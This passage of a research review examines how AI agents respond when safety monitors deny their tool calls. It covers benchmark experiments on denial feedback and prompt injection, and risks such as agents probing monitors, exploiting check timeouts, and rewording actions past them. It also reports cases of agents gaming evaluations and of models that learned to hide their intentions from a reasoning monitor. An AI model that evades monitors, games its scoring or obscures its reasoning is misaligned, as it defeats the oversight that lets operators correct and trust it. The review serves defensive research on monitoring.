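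A rule name also tells a probing agent fairly little. Anthropic lists more than forty kinds of action that auto mode blocks by default. If each had its own name, a denial would carry between five and six bits of information, most of which the agent could infer from its own command. A rationale can also reveal the specific evidence that convinced the reviewer. OpenAI's recovery figure doesn't show how agents use rationales, because every denied agent in its snapshot received one. Only controlled tests, which the next section covers, can show that.

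Redpanda's generic code avoids most of this risk but gives an honest agent too little information to decide whether to remove a bank number, avoid a topic or give up. This is acceptable if a person will read the trace and fix the problem, but less so if the agent has to finish a task overnight.

The generic code can also come with a specific message. When the gateway masks personal data in a model's answer, the agent receives guardrail_intervened and the masked text, in which a label such as {EMAIL} replaces each match. This shows the agent what kind of data the filter caught and where. An operator who chose a generic code to prevent probing should either withhold such answers completely or accept that the masked text reveals more than a rule name would.

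## Experiments on what agents do after a denial

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports a November experiment in which some customer-service agents received a reason for each denial and others only the denial.

### What changed when the monitor named the rule

LeanGuard is a monitor that checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. For example, an agent can exchange an order only if the order belongs to the customer and the customer has confirmed that exact exchange. LeanGuard takes these facts from trusted records, so the agent can't satisfy a rule just by claiming that the customer agreed.

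Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which another model plays the customer. In one condition, an agent whose call was denied learned only that the call had not gone through. In the other, the agent also received the names of the failed rules, the supporting evidence and a hint, for example to ask the customer to confirm the exchange.

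| | Bare denial | Rule, evidence and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denials followed by the same call, denied again | 30% | 22% |
| Recoveries | 34 (5.5% of denied actions) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

A recovery means the agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the action. If feedback made no difference, a gap in recoveries this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.02), and a gap in completed tasks this large about 13% of the time (p = 0.13). So the feedback probably helped agents recover and stop repeating themselves, but it's less clear that it helped them finish their tasks.

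Recoveries also explain only part of the difference in completed tasks. Agents with feedback completed 28 more of the 1,390 tasks, but completed tasks that included a recovery rose by only ten, from 25 to 35. In some of the others, the agent may have dropped a forbidden action sooner and found another legitimate solution, and the rest of the difference may be due to chance.

The largest model is an exception. Its completion rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2% with feedback, although its recoveries rose from 3 to 10. Sankar and colleagues attribute the fall to chance, since each model attempted each task only once per condition and the simulated customer varied. Of the 43 tasks that this model solved only with bare denials, 35 involved no denial in the feedback run, so feedback can't explain those 35 failures. But chance could also have produced some of the smaller models' gains.

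A breakdown of 1,613 denials from both conditions suggests why a reason is useful:

| What the agent needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| A different tool, from its own set | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different values in the call | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action had already happened | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

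A bare denial looks the same in all six situations. In about a fifth of the cases, the agent should have dropped the action, and in the rest it could have done something useful. The agent could identify its situation from even a short code. The experiment doesn't show how well a code would work alone, though, because agents received the rule names, the evidence and the hint together.

Hints can also be risky. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that agents reached the refused result far more often when the denial included recovery advice. Removing the advice greatly reduced this, and adding a typed denial marker reduced it less. LeanGuard's hints are safer when they tell the agent how to satisfy the rule, because the next call still has to pass the same checks.

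Sankar and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for an acceptable version of a denied call. It found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong values, usually in a few thousandths of a second. Most of the corrected calls sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these corrections, so nobody knows how much they would help. Offering a corrected call seems fairly safe when the monitor checks facts in a database. But if the monitor judges wording, the suggested version could be one that it approves by mistake.

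### Why these results don't settle the question of probing

The agents in this experiment had ordinary tasks and little reason to evade the monitor. The rules were also hard to game, since rewording a request doesn't change who owns an order. The experiment is therefore good evidence about honest agents that make mistakes, but almost none about an agent that is trying to get the forbidden result.

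One slightly closer measurement used a language model to review the completed runs for actions that broke the benchmark's written policy, including parts that the Lean rules didn't cover. The model flagged 5.6% of runs with bare denials and 6.5% of those with feedback, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.30). It also made mistakes, partly because it didn't see all the records that LeanGuard used.

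In a separate test with deliberate attacks, the success rate of attacks made through the user's own request fell from 57.9% without a monitor to 5.9% with LeanGuard and feedback. But this test had no group with bare denials, so it can't show whether the feedback helped or hindered the attackers. The agents could also only read data, which stopped most attacks whatever the agents learned from the denials. This restriction also blocked much honest work, and success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

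An experiment to test whether reasons help agents probe a monitor would give agents a goal that conflicts with the rules, vary only the reason they receive for a denial, and count how many attempts they need to reach the forbidden result. The monitor would have to be one that agents can fool, such as a language model judging free text. Testing large models as agents would be especially informative, because they may infer more from a rule name than the small models in Sankar and colleagues' experiment.

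### When the explanation is missing or wrong

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor's explanations by removing or altering them. The monitor uses a language model to predict an action's consequences. If the predicted risk is too high, the monitor blocks the action and returns an explanation with a suggestion. The agent then proposes a new action, which the monitor also checks.

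In one condition, the monitor kept its verdicts but replaced each explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. In another, it reversed both the verdict and the explanation. A third condition replaced the prediction with evidence from running the action in a separate copy of the environment. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B on digital office tasks. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the safety score falls when the agent breaks rules on access or information sharing.

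| Condition | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal explanation | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Evidence from a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |
| Reversed verdict and explanation | 90.1 | 13.7 |

For this model, a relevant explanation raised task completion by about ten points, but the block alone was enough to produce the safety gain. GLM-5.3-Flash showed the same pattern. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, however, unrelated text lowered both task completion and safety, so explanations may also make some agents safer. Evidence from a trial run raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 but slightly lowered those of the other two models.

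A high safety score can be misleading, as the last row of the table shows. The monitor blocked what it classified as safe and allowed what it classified as dangerous, yet the safety score was the highest of all. The agent completed very little, so it had few opportunities to break a rule. Gemini scored 100 for safety in this condition but only 4.7 for completion. An operator who made denials vaguer and then counted only violations could conclude that vagueness had made the agents safer, when they had mostly stopped getting work done.

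Bad advice from a monitor can also lead an honest agent to repeat a denied request, which looks like probing. In one simulated household task, the monitor blocked an agent from pouring water into a mug next to a live power strip and advised switching the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip couldn't be switched off. The agent then proposed pouring the water again. This time the monitor put the risk at 0.45, below its blocking threshold of 0.7, and allowed the action even though the strip was still live.

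Zhao and colleagues also let agents choose whether to consult the predictor, which could not block actions in this setup. In the office tasks, agents changed their next action after roughly nine in ten consultations, but each model's recorded rate of unsafe-to-safe corrections was 20% or less. Some agents took a forecast of zero risk as permission. One filed a compliance report after such a forecast, and the benchmark recorded an access violation. A monitor that gives reasons for allowing an action can therefore mislead an agent too.

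### Revising a plan instead of refusing the task

Sometimes only part of a task is unsafe. A user may ask for a harmless report while a document that the agent reads contains a planted instruction to do something else. If the monitor blocks everything, it stops the attack, but the user doesn't get the report.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TRIAD, whose monitor has three verdicts: proceed, update and refuse. A refusal makes the agent end the task and explain why. An update comes with a written analysis of the user's intention, the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, and any mismatch or security problem. The agent revises its plan, and the monitor checks the new version. The system allows at most three updates per step.

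The main test paired each of 51 harmless tasks with each of 40 malicious instructions, for 2,040 cases. Sun and colleagues placed the instruction either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Averaged over four agent models and both positions, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 74.45% without a monitor to 10.42% with TRIAD. The share of harmless tasks completed rose from 28.45% to 68.60%.

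These gains come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the feedback contributed. Sun and colleagues had trained a 9-billion-parameter model to select one of the three verdicts and write the analysis. When they used the same model in TRIAD without this training, only about 5% of attacks succeeded, but agents completed just 26% of the harmless tasks. The untrained model often returned a refusal where the trained one would have returned a request for an update. Training therefore greatly increased the share of harmless tasks completed, but it also roughly doubled the number of successful attacks. To isolate the effect of the text, someone would have to keep the trained model's verdicts and remove its explanations, as Zhao and colleagues did with their own monitor.

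TRIAD also raised one agent model's average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds. On another benchmark, the four agents refused 0% to 4% of harmless tasks without a monitor and 12.5% to 19% with TRIAD.

Revisions usually ended quickly. After 93% of the first update verdicts, the next check returned proceed or refuse, and only 2.5% reached the limit. This suggests that a strict denial limit would seldom interrupt an agent that uses feedback honestly. The malicious instructions used fixed templates that couldn't be changed in response to the monitor, so the results don't show how well the limit would work against someone who learns from each denial.

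Feedback helps only if the monitor notices the problem. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) presents 45 computer tasks in which an ordinary request has an unsafe shortcut. In one, a user asks an agent to clear their YouTube history, and the easiest way also deletes the history of other websites. The monitor could block an action, explain why and let the agent try again up to twice.

Without the monitor, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the retry limit ended the other two. The monitor turned one unsafe result into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a task that the agent had previously completed safely. In a separate test, the same monitor correctly classified only half the actions from tasks of this kind, and better explanations would have made little difference to the hazards it missed.

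### One structured result and four interventions

In these experiments, the agent does most of the work after a denial. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, give more of it to the enforcement point. Their system monitors applications in which one or more agents work with tools and with each other. Each check returns a yes-or-no value for whether it found a violation, together with a rationale. The application's owner decides in advance what a violation of each check should trigger:

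| Intervention | What happens | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The action goes ahead | No violation |
| Reflection | The action goes ahead, and the agent receives feedback | Mistakes that the agent can correct |
| Confirmation | The action waits for the user's approval | Ambiguous or sensitive actions |
| Block | The action doesn't happen | Clear violations |

If several checks find a violation, the strictest intervention applies. Suppose one agent retrieves company statistics and another emails a summary, but a planted instruction makes the second agent add an outside recipient. One check finds that the user may not have intended this email, which requires confirmation. Another finds private records in the message, which requires a block. The system blocks the email without having to interpret either rationale.

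The yes-or-no value gives less detail than a reason code. One check can cover both a message's format and any credentials in it, but the owner can choose only one intervention for that check. To give a wrong file type a gentler response than a leaked password, the owner needs two checks. Reflection also needs care, because feedback that arrives after an email has been sent can't bring it back.

MAS-Guard lets the owner set a deadline for its checks. If they take too long, it cancels the unfinished ones, records the timeout and lets the action through. LeanGuard instead denies the call when it lacks the information to decide. Letting the action through keeps a slow monitor from halting the application, but it gives an attacker a reason to slow the checks down. If the owner could set a separate intervention for "no decision", they could require confirmation for payments and let harmless searches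 through.

Across six benchmarks and three agent models, MAS-Guard reduced the share of successful attacks from 27–31% to 4–9%. Success on harmless tasks fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. Kachuee and colleagues measured how much different groups of checks contributed, but not how much each of the four interventions did, so these results don't show whether reflection works better than a block.

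They also worry that someone could run the system in a simulation and use its feedback to develop stronger attacks, so they haven't published the exact instructions for the models behind the checks. This makes the attacks harder to prepare, but also makes the results harder to reproduce.

### Three ways a reason reaches an agent

All of the experiments above study what happens within a session. The agent reads the reason, keeps it in its context and uses it for the next attempt. When the session ends, the agent loses this information unless it has a memory that carries over. Denial limits work best within a session, because the monitor sees every attempt.

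An agent may also look for information about how it is judged. The independent evaluator METR found that the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

Reasons also reach agents through their developers, who read the logs and change the agent's instructions or tools. Operators often want this. A developer who sees hundreds of denials for a missing customer ID can make the agent ask for the ID at the start. The change helps every later session, even though no agent remembers a denial.

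Developers can also cause gaming unintentionally. If a developer tries ten versions of an agent's instructions and keeps the one with the fewest denials, that version may follow the rules best, or it may happen to describe forbidden actions in words that the monitor misses. The denial count would be the same in both cases, so someone has to review a sample of the allowed actions. Developers can also automate the search. Kachuee and colleagues improved their monitor's instructions with an agent that studied the monitor's failures and proposed revisions, and an attacker could use the same method to refine requests that get past the monitor.

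Finally, a developer can use a monitor's verdicts or codes to train the agent, for example by lowering its reward after each denial. This changes the model itself, so the agent can avoid denials in later sessions without seeing a reason. It may learn to follow the rule, but it may also learn to avoid detection. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) found that models trained too hard against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their intentions while continuing to misbehave.

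A denial limit does not protect against this, because the failed attempts happened during training and the finished agent may pass on its first try. A code can also make the training signal more precise than a bare denial, because it names the check that failed. Whether the agent learns the rule or the monitor's blind spots from that signal depends on how closely the check matches what the operator cares about. To find out which it has learned, the developer needs a second check that was not used in training.
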